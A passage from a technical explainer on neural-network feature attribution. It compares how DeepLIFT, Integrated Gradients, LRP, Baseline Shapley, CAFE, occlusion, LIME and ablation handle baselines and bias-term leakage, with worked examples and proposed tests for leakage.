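### Methods that run the whole network on the baseline

DeepLIFT, a method from 2017, replaces the many small steps of Integrated Gradients with one large step at each neuron. Its standard version, the Rescale rule, works as follows:

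1. Run the network on the input and on the baseline, and record each neuron's pre-activation in both runs. Call them z and z̄.
2. For each neuron, divide the change in its output by the change in its pre-activation.
3. Work back from the output to the features as for an ordinary gradient, but use this ratio wherever the chain rule needs the slope of a nonlinear function.
4. Multiply the result for each feature by xᵢ - rᵢ.

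The ratio in step 2 is

$$g = \frac{\varphi(z) - \varphi(\bar z)}{z - \bar z}$$

which is the average slope of the nonlinear function between the two pre-activations. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* derives this form of the rule and finds that DeepLIFT usually comes close to Integrated Gradients. The two diverge in networks that multiply neurons' outputs together. The paper's example is ReLU(x₁ - 1) × ReLU(x₂). At (3, 2), with a baseline of zeros, the output rises from 0 to 4, but DeepLIFT gives each feature a score of 4 if the product keeps its ordinary gradient, so completeness fails.

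Both methods compute their starting point with the full network, including its bias terms. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ - 3), with the input (2, 2) and a baseline of zeros. Its pre-activation rises from -3 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the ratio of output change to pre-activation change is 1/4 and each feature scores 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores. The scores were also the same for ReLU(x₁ + x₂) at (2, -1) with the leaking baseline (0, -3). Nothing leaks here because the baseline is zero, but the bias term starts the neuron three units below its threshold, as the baseline value of -3 did. A zero baseline therefore prevents leakage in these methods, but the bias can still shift the starting point.

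The version of SHAP with a single fixed baseline, Baseline Shapley, gives feature i the score

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}}) - f(x_S)\big]$$

Here n is the number of features, and S ranges over every set of features that excludes i. The input x_S takes the features in S from the explained input and the rest from the baseline. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. Each term requires running the full network on a mixture of the two inputs, so a non-zero baseline leaks into every mixture that contains some of its values.

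Switching from Integrated Gradients to Shapley values doesn't remove the masking. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) shows that the two methods agree exactly whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, as a linear model is. They also agree on simple products such as x₁x₂, but not on x₁x₂². For that function at (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, Baseline Shapley gives each feature 1/2, while Integrated Gradients gives 1/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂. In simulations with ReLU networks and a baseline of 0.5 for every feature, Feng and colleagues found only modest differences between the methods.

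They recommend Baseline Shapley because it also works for decision trees, which have no gradients. Trees have no weights or bias terms either, so the definition of leakage doesn't apply to them. Masking can still occur, as in the tree-based loan model.

### Methods that assume a baseline of zeros

Gradient times input implicitly sets the baseline rᵢ to 0, because it multiplies the gradient by xᵢ where Integrated Gradients uses xᵢ - rᵢ. Basic LRP does the same, but when computing the gradient it replaces the slope of each nonlinear function with the ratio φ(z)/z. This is the DeepLIFT ratio with both z̄ and φ(z̄) set to 0. *Towards better understanding* proves that LRP equals gradient times input in ReLU networks. LRP also equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no bias terms and its nonlinear functions pass through the origin.

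In a ReLU network without bias terms, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the same scores as the three methods above, because such a network is homogeneous. Dejl and colleagues report that CAFE does too when its conflict setting is 0. If the five methods give different scores on another network, the cause must be its bias terms, its nonlinear functions or a different baseline.

Gradient times input and LRP take no baseline, so a badly chosen one cannot leak into their scores. In networks with bias terms, however, their scores can fail to add up to the output. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ - 3) at (2, 2), both methods give each feature a score of 2, for a total of 4, but the output is 1. The difference is the bias term, -3, for which neither method reports a score.

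LRP also depends on φ(0) being 0. A sigmoid neuron with a pre-activation of 0.01 outputs about 0.5025, so the ratio LRP uses, output divided by pre-activation, is about 50, but the slope of a sigmoid never exceeds 0.25. In the experiments in *Towards better understanding*, LRP did not produce meaningful scores for networks with sigmoid or softplus activations.

Some image methods apply the same multiplication to a hidden layer. LayerCAM, for example, multiplies a hidden layer's activity by its positive gradients to mark the image regions that support a class. Cui and Fan object that LayerCAM has no stated baseline for this activity. The implicit baseline is a hidden layer of all zeros, which even a black image may not produce in a network with bias terms.

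### The bias-free starting point in CAFE

CAFE measures each neuron's change from its value in the bias-free copy. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ - 3) at (2, 2), with a baseline of zeros, it gives each feature a score of 2 and the bias term a score of -3. The feature scores match those from LRP, and the bias score makes the total correct. But the copy removes only bias terms, so it processes a baseline of (3, 2) like any other input, and CAFE leaks as DeepLIFT does.

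A benchmark by Dejl and colleagues fits this grouping. They explained fully connected networks on seven tabular datasets and measured infidelity, the error in using the scores to predict how the output changes when features change, so lower is better. Gradient times input, LRP and CAFE at setting 0, which all start hidden neurons at zero, had identical infidelity on six of the seven datasets. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, each had 12.85 for small changes, while DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients both had 12.01. On a credit dataset, the first group had 14.52 and the second 13.81. CAFE at its default setting did better than both groups, with 11.94 on COMPAS and 11.89 on the credit dataset.

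At setting 0, CAFE did slightly worse on both datasets than the methods that keep the bias terms, so starting from the bias-free copy doesn't guarantee better scores. Every method that takes a baseline used zeros, so the benchmark can't measure how much a leaking baseline would have hurt the results.

### A neuron whose scores change sign

Dejl and colleagues also scored a single GELU neuron with several methods, at the input (2, 2) with the baseline (1, 1). Weights of 50 and -51 and no bias term reproduce their scores, so the neuron computes

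$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{GELU}(50x_1 - 51x_2)$$

The neuron is its own bias-free copy. At the baseline it receives products of 50 and -51, so the baseline leaks.

The pre-activation is -1 at the baseline and 100 - 102 = -2 at the input. GELU(-1) is about -0.159 and GELU(-2) about -0.046, so the DeepLIFT ratio is

$$\frac{-0.0455 - (-0.1587)}{-2 - (-1)} \approx -0.1132$$

Each feature is 1 above its baseline value, so DeepLIFT gives x₁ a score of 1 × 50 × (-0.1132) ≈ -5.66 and x₂ a score of 1 × (-51) × (-0.1132) ≈ 5.77.

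LRP uses reference values of zero, so its ratio is GELU(-2)/(-2) ≈ 0.0228. It gives x₁ a score of 2 × 50 × 0.0228 ≈ 2.28 and x₂ a score of 2 × (-51) × 0.0228 ≈ -2.32. Both scores have the opposite sign from DeepLIFT's.

The reversal comes from the shape of GELU. As its input falls from 0, the output drops to about -0.17, near an input of -0.75, and then climbs back towards 0. Between 0 and -2 the output falls slightly overall, so the average slope is positive. With the baseline (1, 1), the neuron's input starts at -1, which is already past the bottom of this dip. Between -1 and -2 the output rises as the input falls, so the average slope is negative and a positive weight produces a negative score.

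DeepLIFT with a baseline of zeros gives exactly the same scores as LRP, so the choice of method isn't the cause. The table shows how the same change of baseline affects other methods.

| Method | x₁ from (1, 1) | x₂ from (1, 1) | x₁ from (0, 0) | x₂ from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | -5.66 | 5.77 | 2.28 | -2.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | -5.66 | 5.77 | 2.28 | -2.32 |
| Baseline Shapley | 24.56 | -24.44 | 49.98 | -50.02 |
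| CAFE, setting 0 | -0.05 | 0.16 | 2.28 | -2.32 |
| CAFE, setting 1 | 49.11 | -49.00 | 99.95 | -100.00 |

(The table that Dejl and colleagues printed has the two Integrated Gradients scores in reverse order, but the formula and their own text give x₁ the negative one.)

Apart from rounding, each pair of scores adds up to 0.11 with the baseline (1, 1) and to -0.05 with a baseline of zeros. Baseline Shapley scores have the same signs with both baselines, but they are about half as large with (1, 1). The method averages over the two orders in which the inputs can change. If x₁ changes from 1 to 2 first, the pre-activation jumps from -1 to 49 and the output jumps by about 49.16. If x₂ changes first, the later change in x₁ moves the output only from about 0 to -0.05. With a baseline of zeros, the first jump is 100 because the baseline doesn't already contain part of x₁.

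Gradient times input gives scores of -8.52 and 8.69. Its implicit baseline is zero, but its signs match those from the leaking baseline because it uses only the slope at -2, which is negative. A method with an implicit zero baseline can therefore reverse the signs for a reason other than leakage.

The signs from the zero baseline aren't simply right either, because the effect of x₁ depends on x₂. If x₁ alone drops to 0, the output moves from -0.05 to almost exactly 0, so x₁ lowers the output a little. If x₂ is already 0, the same x₁ raises the output by 100. One number can't represent both effects. The leaking baseline adds another ambiguity, since a reader who sees -5.66 can't tell whether the sign reflects x₁ or where the baseline left the neuron.

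The large scores are a separate problem, which Dejl and colleagues call attribution score explosion. From the baseline (1, 1), x₂ can raise the output by at most 0.16, but DeepLIFT gives it a score of 5.77. This happens when large opposing products nearly cancel, and a zero baseline doesn't prevent it. CAFE at setting 0 limits the problem with the baseline (1, 1), but not with a zero baseline.

### Methods that replace part of the input

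Occlusion changes one feature, or one patch of an image, to a fixed value and records how much the output drops. In the linear model above, replacing x₁ = 4 with 3 lowers the output by 2, which is the same score x₁ gets with the baseline (3, 2). LIME switches many random combinations of image regions on and off, then fits a linear model to the outputs and uses its coefficients as scores. In both methods, the network processes the replacement values as part of a real input.

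A zero baseline doesn't prevent this distortion, because the rest of the input stays in place. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(p₁ - p₂) for two neighbouring pixels and so responds to edges. In a uniform grey area where both pixels are 0.6, it outputs 0. If p₂ is set to 0, the neuron outputs 0.6, as it would at a real edge. The zeroed pixel contributes 0 to the neuron's sum, but its contrast with the remaining pixel creates a false edge.

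*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* documented the effect in whole networks in 2022. When the researchers blacked out patches of a flatworm photograph, the image classifier ResNet-50 labelled it a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. They also blacked out half of every test photograph in small squares. The predictions, which had been spread across the ImageNet classes, became concentrated in a few, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton.

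Scores based on such predictions are unreliable. When the researchers ran LIME on the same images with eight replacement colours, its top-ranked regions agreed barely more often than random choices would. A common check on attributions removes the highest-scoring regions first and measures how quickly the prediction changes. Removing random regions changed ResNet-50's predictions about as quickly, so the check couldn't distinguish LIME's scores from random scores.

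The researchers found two remedies. One was to retrain the network on images with half of their patches blacked out. The other was to use a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and handles each as a token. A developer can delete tokens, so no replacement value enters the network. The transformer mostly kept its original predictions, or made related ones, even without large parts of the image. Deletion is the cleanest way to avoid choosing a baseline, but it requires an architecture that accepts inputs of varying length.

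A 2026 follow-up, *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found that the problem is not limited to black patches. It tested a vision transformer with black patches, the language model Llama-3.1-8B with words replaced by the string "UNKWORDS", and a tree-based model with features replaced by their means. (Both papers call the effect missingness bias, which is unrelated to the missingness rule for scores.) Built-in support for missing values did not reliably fix the problem. On two of the three tabular datasets, the tree model's own option for missing features may have made the shift in its predictions worse.

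The follow-up proposes MCal, a correction that takes little compute. It leaves the network unchanged and trains a linear layer on its class scores, so that the prediction for a partly blanked input matches the prediction for the intact one. This reduced the shift, and on brain scans it improved the rankings from LIME and SHAP. But the attribution scores then explain the corrected model, whose hidden neurons still respond to the blanks. The training target is also debatable, because it rewards keeping the original prediction even when the blanked features were the evidence for it.

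### Replacing parts of the network

Researchers use the same idea on components inside a network. To measure how much a component matters, they ablate it, replacing its output with a fixed or random value, and record how much worse the network performs. The replacement value acts as a baseline for the later layers.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two reasons performance drops when a component is ablated. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers need. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes later layers respond as if the input were different or puts them in states that never occurred in training. Only the part of the drop caused by deletion measures what the component contributed.

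To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage across a set of inputs. Like any constant, it contains no information about the particular input. If another value does more damage, they argue, the excess must come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences that mention two people and require the model to name the one who receives something. For the median component, the damage from the best constant was

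- 11.1 per cent of the damage from zeros,
- 17.7 per cent of the damage from the component's value on another random input,
- 33.0 per cent of the damage from its mean value.

By this reasoning, almost nine tenths of the importance that zero ablation assigns to a typical component is an artefact. Zero is the only value that can't leak as an input, but it is the worst of the three inside the network. For example, suppose a component always outputs 5, and the next layer subtracts 5 with a bias term. The component carries no information about the input, but replacing its output with 0 sends -5 to the rest of the network, a value that never occurred in training. Replacing the output with its mean, 5, changes nothing.

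*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a model cut down for a single task had to keep more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation to maintain good performance.

The best constant also depends on assumptions. Li and Janson fit it to inputs from one task, so it can carry information about what those inputs have in common. Whether a component should get credit for that shared information depends on the question being asked, as it does with a mean baseline for input features.

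### Baselines for language models

For a language model, Integrated Gradients follows a path from baseline embeddings to the actual ones and adds up the scores within each token (a word or part of a word). Researchers disagree on which embeddings represent "no information", and recent work uses at least four kinds.

All-zero embeddings remain a common baseline. *DBR* (2025) uses them to find words that a classifier relies on as shortcuts. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon et al., 2025) compares zeros with the embedding of a mask token, the embedding of a padding token, and the mean of all embeddings. Its model rates how strongly a text expresses agency, the drive to set and reach goals. All four baselines keep the model's usual embeddings for the markers at the start and end of the text, so that these markers score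 zero. The zero baseline therefore contains non-zero values, and it leaks unless the markers are treated as bias terms, as CAFE treats the CLS token.

A token ID of 0 is also easy to confuse with a zero embedding. In *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025), the baseline for one method replaces every token's ID with 0 and uses the resulting embeddings. An ID is a position in the vocabulary, and the entry at position 0, which is the exclamation mark in GPT-2's vocabulary, has its own embedding.

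Models that take both text and images need a baseline for each. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) replaces the user's text with padding tokens and the picture with a black image, and leaves the surrounding template unchanged. Padding embeddings and normalised black pixels generally aren't zero, and neither is the template. The scores therefore measure what the user's text and picture add to an otherwise intact prompt, which is a sensible contrast but not a comparison with an inactive network.

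*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives the best argument for using a baseline that leaks. Its model is a diffusion language model, which is trained to fill in masked tokens at every position and so learns that the mask embedding means "no information here". Ordinary language models, which predict one token after another, never learn to treat zeros or padding this way. On this view, a good baseline is one the network has learned to treat as absent, whatever its values.

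The argument is persuasive for the baseline itself, but it has two gaps. A mask still indicates that some token belongs in that position, so the method doesn't attribute the effect of the text's length to any token. The paper also describes the path as made of states that the model has trained on, but this is true only of the two ends. During training, each position holds either a mask or a real token, whereas Integrated Gradients computes most of its gradients at blends of the two.

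## How to test a set of scores for leakage

Leakage can be tested by running the bias-free copy on the baseline. This test follows from the definition of leakage, since Dejl and colleagues raise the concern but propose no test for it. Other checks help show how much a leak matters.

| Step | Origin | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the output at the baseline | Published practice | Leaks that reach the output | Leaks that cancel out or that ReLU blocks |
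| 2. Run the bias-free copy on the baseline | Follows from the definition | Any leak | How much the scores change |
| 3. Plant a feature with a known effect | Published practice, with a change that follows from the definition | Masking of that feature | Masking of other features |
| 4. Recompute with other baselines | Published practice | Sensitivity to the baseline | Which baseline is right |
| 5. Vary the fill value in deletion tests | Published practice | Rankings that depend on the fill value | Scores of the wrong size |

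### Step 1: the output at the baseline

The near-zero check that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended is more informative when run on the bias-free copy. If the network's nonlinear functions map 0 to 0, any non-zero output from the copy must come from the baseline's values, so the baseline leaks. The original network's output doesn't show whether the baseline leaks, because bias terms also contribute to it. For example, the linear model M(x) = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 1 outputs 1 at both (0, 0), which doesn't leak, and (3, -2), which does.

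If a baseline is leak-free, the copy outputs zero, but the copy can also output zero for a baseline that leaks. This happens in the one-neuron network 1 - ReLU(1 - x) with the baseline r = 1.

Many common baselines fail a simple output check. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Back to the Baseline* that an image with no information should give nearly equal scores for every class. But when they tested images containing only a standard baseline, such as noise or a single colour, the network confidently predicted a class for most of them. Bias terms may explain some of these predictions, since they used the original network.

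### Step 2: the bias-free copy, layer by layer

The second step applies the definition directly:

1. Merge any batch normalisation into the neighbouring linear layers, then set every bias term to zero, including learned tokens such as CLS.
2. Run the copy on an input of zeros. If any neuron is active, some part of the network doesn't map 0 to 0 and needs repair first.
3. Run the copy on the baseline. In every layer, record each neuron's pre-activation and the absolute sizes of the products that it adds up.
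4. Do the same for the real input and compare the totals.

For a layer with weights W, let a(r) be the list of numbers that reaches it when the copy runs on the baseline, and a(x) the list when it runs on the input. The comparison is then

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} |W_{ij}\,a_i(r)|}{\sum_{i,j} |W_{ij}\,a_i(x)|}$$

This ratio is not an established measure. It is 0 in every layer if the baseline doesn't leak, and above 0 in at least one layer if it does. The table gives first-layer values for three networks from earlier sections.

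| Network and input | Baseline | Pre-activations at baseline | Pre-activations at input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M at (4, 2) | (3, 2) | 12 | 14 | 12/14 ≈ 0.86 |
| M at (4, 2) | (3, -2) | 0 | 14 | 12/14 ≈ 0.86 |
| 1 - ReLU(1 - x) at 2 | 1 | -1 | -2 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| XNOR at (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 1 and -1 | 4/2 = 2 |

Checking the pre-activations alone isn't enough. In the second and fourth rows, all the pre-activations are zero at the baseline, but only because non-zero products cancel.

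The ratio has no threshold at which a leak becomes serious. A ratio of 0.86 doesn't mean that 86 per cent of the credit is missing, and the active neurons may not influence the output at all. A ratio of 0 can also be falsely reassuring, because recoding the features can remove a leak without changing the scores. A developer therefore also has to check what 0 represents in each feature after preprocessing.

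Anyone who uses CAFE already has part of this information, because Dejl and colleagues designed it to run the copy on the baseline.

Picard and colleagues propose a baseline based on a similar idea, but use the original network. They search for an image at which every number entering the last layer is zero, so that only that layer's bias terms produce the class scores. To keep the image statistically similar to photographs, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset's average and adjust only the phases, which determine where the patterns fall. The resulting images differ greatly between networks. Picard and colleagues designed them to fill in the deleted pixels in deletion tests, and suggest that attribution methods that mask pixels could benefit from them too.

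But an inactive last layer doesn't show that a baseline is free of leakage. In the one-neuron network, every baseline r of 1 or more meets the requirement, because the hidden neuron then outputs 0. The leak-free baseline r = 0 doesn't meet it, because the bias term sets the hidden neuron to 1. At x = 2, Integrated Gradients gives x full credit when r = 0 but none when r is 1 or more.

### Step 3: a planted feature

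Sarpong and Commey describe a published test for text classifiers in which researchers insert a shortcut into the training data, such as a word that gives away the label, and verify that the trained model uses it. They then check whether an attribution method ranks the shortcut near the top. Human judgements of which words matter can't replace this test, because they don't show what the model relies on. The same approach can test a baseline if the researcher also varies the shortcut's baseline value.

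The simulation by Koenen and Wright, with the rule Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise, is easy to adapt. X₂, which averages 2, can serve as the planted feature:

1. Train a ReLU network on 2,000 examples, without standardising the features.
2. Verify that the network uses X₂. Lowering X₂ from 2 to 0 in new examples should lower the output by about 2.
3. Set X₂ to 2 and compute the Integrated Gradients scores with three baselines. In these, X₂ is 0, 1 or 2 and every other feature is 0.
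4. Repeat with X₂ set to 3.

If the network fits the rule perfectly, X₂ gets the following scores:

| Value of X₂ | Drop in output when X₂ becomes 0 | Score, baseline value 0 | Score, baseline value 1 | Score, baseline value 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The 0 in the first row shows that the scores can miss a feature the network relies on, but it isn't evidence of leakage by itself, because missingness alone guarantees it. The second row is a better test because X₂ never equals its baseline value there. Its score still falls by one for each unit added to the baseline.

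The other features' scores are also worth checking. The rule adds up the four effects, so if the network fit it perfectly, changing the baseline value of X₂ would not change the other scores. If they do change noticeably, the baseline is also shifting the starting point of hidden neurons that respond to several features, as it did for ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with the baseline (0, -3).

The test covers only the planted feature and needs a network trained for the purpose. A developer can't run it on a finished network but can train a second one with the same architecture and preprocessing. Someone also has to decide which score is correct, because X₂ = 3 should score 3 if the reader wants total effects but 1, as in the last column, if the reader wants a comparison with an average case.

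### Step 4: several baselines

By completeness, the total of the scores from a zero baseline minus the total from r is

$$f(r) - f(0)$$

Two runs of the network are therefore enough to find how much the total credit falls when r replaces zeros as the baseline. For M and the baseline (3, 2), it falls by 13 - 1 = 12. The formula can't detect credit that moves between features without changing the total, so a developer also has to compare the scores themselves. It is best to compare signs and ranks on each input before averaging, and to include among the baselines both zeros and one that leaks according to step 2.

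Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, ran a check of this kind on a network that detects depression from recordings of brain activity. Their data came from 70 patients and 70 healthy people, with 19 electrodes each, and the network classified about 91 per cent of people correctly. They computed Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zeros and from random noise with the mean and variance of the training data. (Their results section calls the second baseline "subject-specific", which doesn't match this description.)

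They then ranked the electrodes by their average scores and compared the two rankings. Kendall's tau, which measures how often two rankings put pairs of items in the same order, was consistently high. The overlap between the highest-ranked electrodes also varied little. Šarčević and Frid conclude that the main patterns were reasonably stable.

This is weak evidence that leakage is harmless. Šarčević and Frid took absolute values before averaging, which would hide any change in a score's sign. They also standardised each electrode's signal, so in a linear model their comparison could miss leakage completely. If the signal and the noise are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, the average absolute value of x - r is √2 times that of x for every electrode. All the average scores grow by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same even though the noise baseline leaks.

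An older study by Haug and colleagues compared more baselines on tabular data, using five datasets and four attribution methods (Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP). They replaced the highest-scoring features with random noise and measured how much the model's predictions got worse. No baseline was best in every case. Uniform random values and the training example furthest from the input often did no better than a random baseline. Samples of training data, constant values and the input with added noise did well. Haug and colleagues suggest that baselines work better the more closely they follow the data.

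Their results don't show whether zeros are better than means, because they standardised the continuous features, which sets those features' means to zero. The success of the input with noise added is also a reason for caution, because in a linear model this baseline gives each feature a score equal to its weight times a random number, whatever the feature's value.

Comparisons like these measure sensitivity but can't identify the right baseline. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) tested scores on practical tasks, such as finding features that a model relies on by mistake. The choice of baseline changed the results of Integrated Gradients, but the results with both baselines were often close to random guessing. The paper concludes that nobody can know the right baseline in advance without strong additional knowledge of the data and the model. Specialists disagree about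 the right baseline even for images. Sarpong and Commey call a zero baseline "almost always wrong" for them, while Cui and Fan consider an all-zero image the closest match to how people and models perceive pictures.

Sarpong and Commey consider dependence on the baseline a fault only if researchers leave their baseline unstated or present their scores as the only correct ones. When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey advise checking first that both explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing the baselines, and then measuring the numerical error in each. The disagreement comes from the methods themselves only if all of these match. In the EEG study, DeepSHAP's ranking of electrodes differed markedly from the other methods' rankings, with a tau of 0.36 to 0.44. But DeepSHAP used 40 real recordings as baselines, so the difference could come from the baselines, the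 method or both.

### Step 5: deletion tests

A deletion test replaces features with a fill value, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and rates the scores by how quickly the output falls. If the fill value is also the baseline, the test can't reveal that the baseline distorts the scores.

In a linear model, replacing xᵢ with rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ - rᵢ), which is the Integrated Gradients score with baseline r. These scores therefore always produce the best possible order, however badly r leaks. For M at (4, 2), the scores were 8 and 6 with a zero baseline, and 2 and 12 with the baseline (3, -2). The table shows the output as each feature is replaced.

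| Fill value | Replace x₁ first | Replace x₂ first | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 15, 7, 1 | 15, 9, 1 | x₁ first |
| (3, -2) | 15, 13, 1 | 15, 3, 1 | x₂ first |

Each fill value favours the scores computed with the same baseline.

In a related result, Picard and colleagues prove that when the fill value is zero, the best methods for a linear model are gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE, which averages over random masks. When the test adds uniform noise instead, they find that the best methods are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. This is because the average effect of adding noise to a feature depends on the feature's weight and not on its value.

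The problem also affects large networks. Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet-50. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the fill value. Insertion tests, which restore pixels instead of deleting them, gave more stable rankings. But about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data, so the stability may reflect how the network handles such images rather than the quality of the scores.

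Using a generative model to fill the gaps doesn't solve the problem. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. When the test deletes the snow, the generative model fills the gap with new snow, so the classifier can still rely on it.

#### Information in the shape of the mask

Some deletion tests train a new classifier on the altered images so that it can adapt to the fill value. Researchers then treat low accuracy as evidence that the deleted pixels contained important information. But Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that the shape of the deleted area can itself reveal the class. Suppose a classifier must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method marks the object's pixels, the test deletes them,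 and the new classifier learns to use the position of the deleted area to tell which side the object was on. Accuracy stays high, so the test rates the good method poorly.

To measure the effect, Rong and colleagues trained a classifier only on the masks, which mark the pixels a test would delete but contain none of the image. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this classifier reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for one trained on the full images. This leak is separate from reference leakage because it affects the test used to judge the scores, not the scores themselves.

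Their remedy is to make the deleted pixels hard to recognise. They replace each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. Each of the four direct neighbours has a weight of 1/6, and each diagonal one has a weight of 1/12. If neighbouring pixels are missing too, they solve a set of linear equations to fill them all in together.

Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by deleting the most important pixels first and once by deleting the least important first. With a fixed fill value, the two rankings had a correlation of -0.01. One version of Integrated Gradients came last among four when the most important pixels were deleted first, but came top when the least important were. With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.61. Training a new classifier no longer made much difference to the rankings, so they dropped that step, which cut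 the computing time to about 1 per cent of what it had been. They call the resulting test ROAD.

ROAD is better for images than a fixed fill value, but it doesn't test for reference leakage. Agreement between two rankings doesn't make either correct. In a uniformly black area, the neighbours' average is also black, so deleting a pixel there changes almost nothing even if the network relies on the area being black. The method also needs neighbouring values that resemble each other, which most tabular data don't have.

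#### Attribution error

Cui and Fan would abandon deletion tests because, they argue, removing one part of an input destroys its relationships with the other parts. They give the example of a couple who have a child. Without the man there would be no child, so a removal test gives him all the credit, but it would also give the woman all the credit for the same reason.

They prefer to measure attribution error, the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output that the scores should explain. On 1,194 photographs, they compared their version of Integrated Gradients with ODAM, which multiplies hidden features by their gradients, for the object detector DETR. The average error for class probabilities was 0.98 for ODAM and 0.27 for their method on the same hidden layer. Their method's error fell to 0.03 at a layer closer to the output. On VGG, an image classifier, their method's error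 at the last stage was 0.13, against 17.1 for LayerCAM. They acknowledge that ODAM has a different baseline, so the comparison isn't strictly fair.

Attribution error in effect checks completeness, a check that Sarpong and Commey call trivial for methods that satisfy completeness by design. It can therefore reveal numerical mistakes but not leakage. In the one-neuron network, for example, the baseline r = 1 leaks but has an attribution error of zero.

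A developer who still wants a deletion test should therefore use several fill values, including at least one that differs from the baseline, and publish the ranking for each. For images, ROAD can supply one of the fill values.

### What to report with the scores

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution scores, which they offer as a suggestion and not as an agreed standard. One item is the baseline itself. If a study draws baselines from a distribution, it should name the distribution and the number of samples. Other items bear on leakage too:

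- The exact output that the scores explain, such as a class score before softmax or a probability.
- Any change to the scores before display, such as taking absolute values, which hides changes of sign.
- The number of integration steps and the remaining numerical error.
- At least one measure of how well the scores match the model's behaviour and one of their stability.
- Known weaknesses that apply to the case at hand.

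In Sarpong and Commey's worked example, the baseline for a ResNet-50 classifier is a heavily blurred copy of the photograph. They report 200 integration steps, an error below 1 per cent and an insertion score of 0.74. They don't state the fill value for the insertion test, although they warn that the result depends on it.

The checklist also omits several facts that a reader needs to judge leakage. These are the baseline's values as they enter the first layer, what zero means for each feature at that point, the outputs of the network and its bias-free copy at the baseline, and the scores from at least one other baseline. For M at (4, 2), a short report could state that the scores 2 and 0 add up to the rise in output from 13 at the baseline (3, 2) to 15. It could also state that the features entered the model unscaled, that the copy outputs 12 at the baseline, and that a baseline of zeros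 gives scores of 8 and 6.
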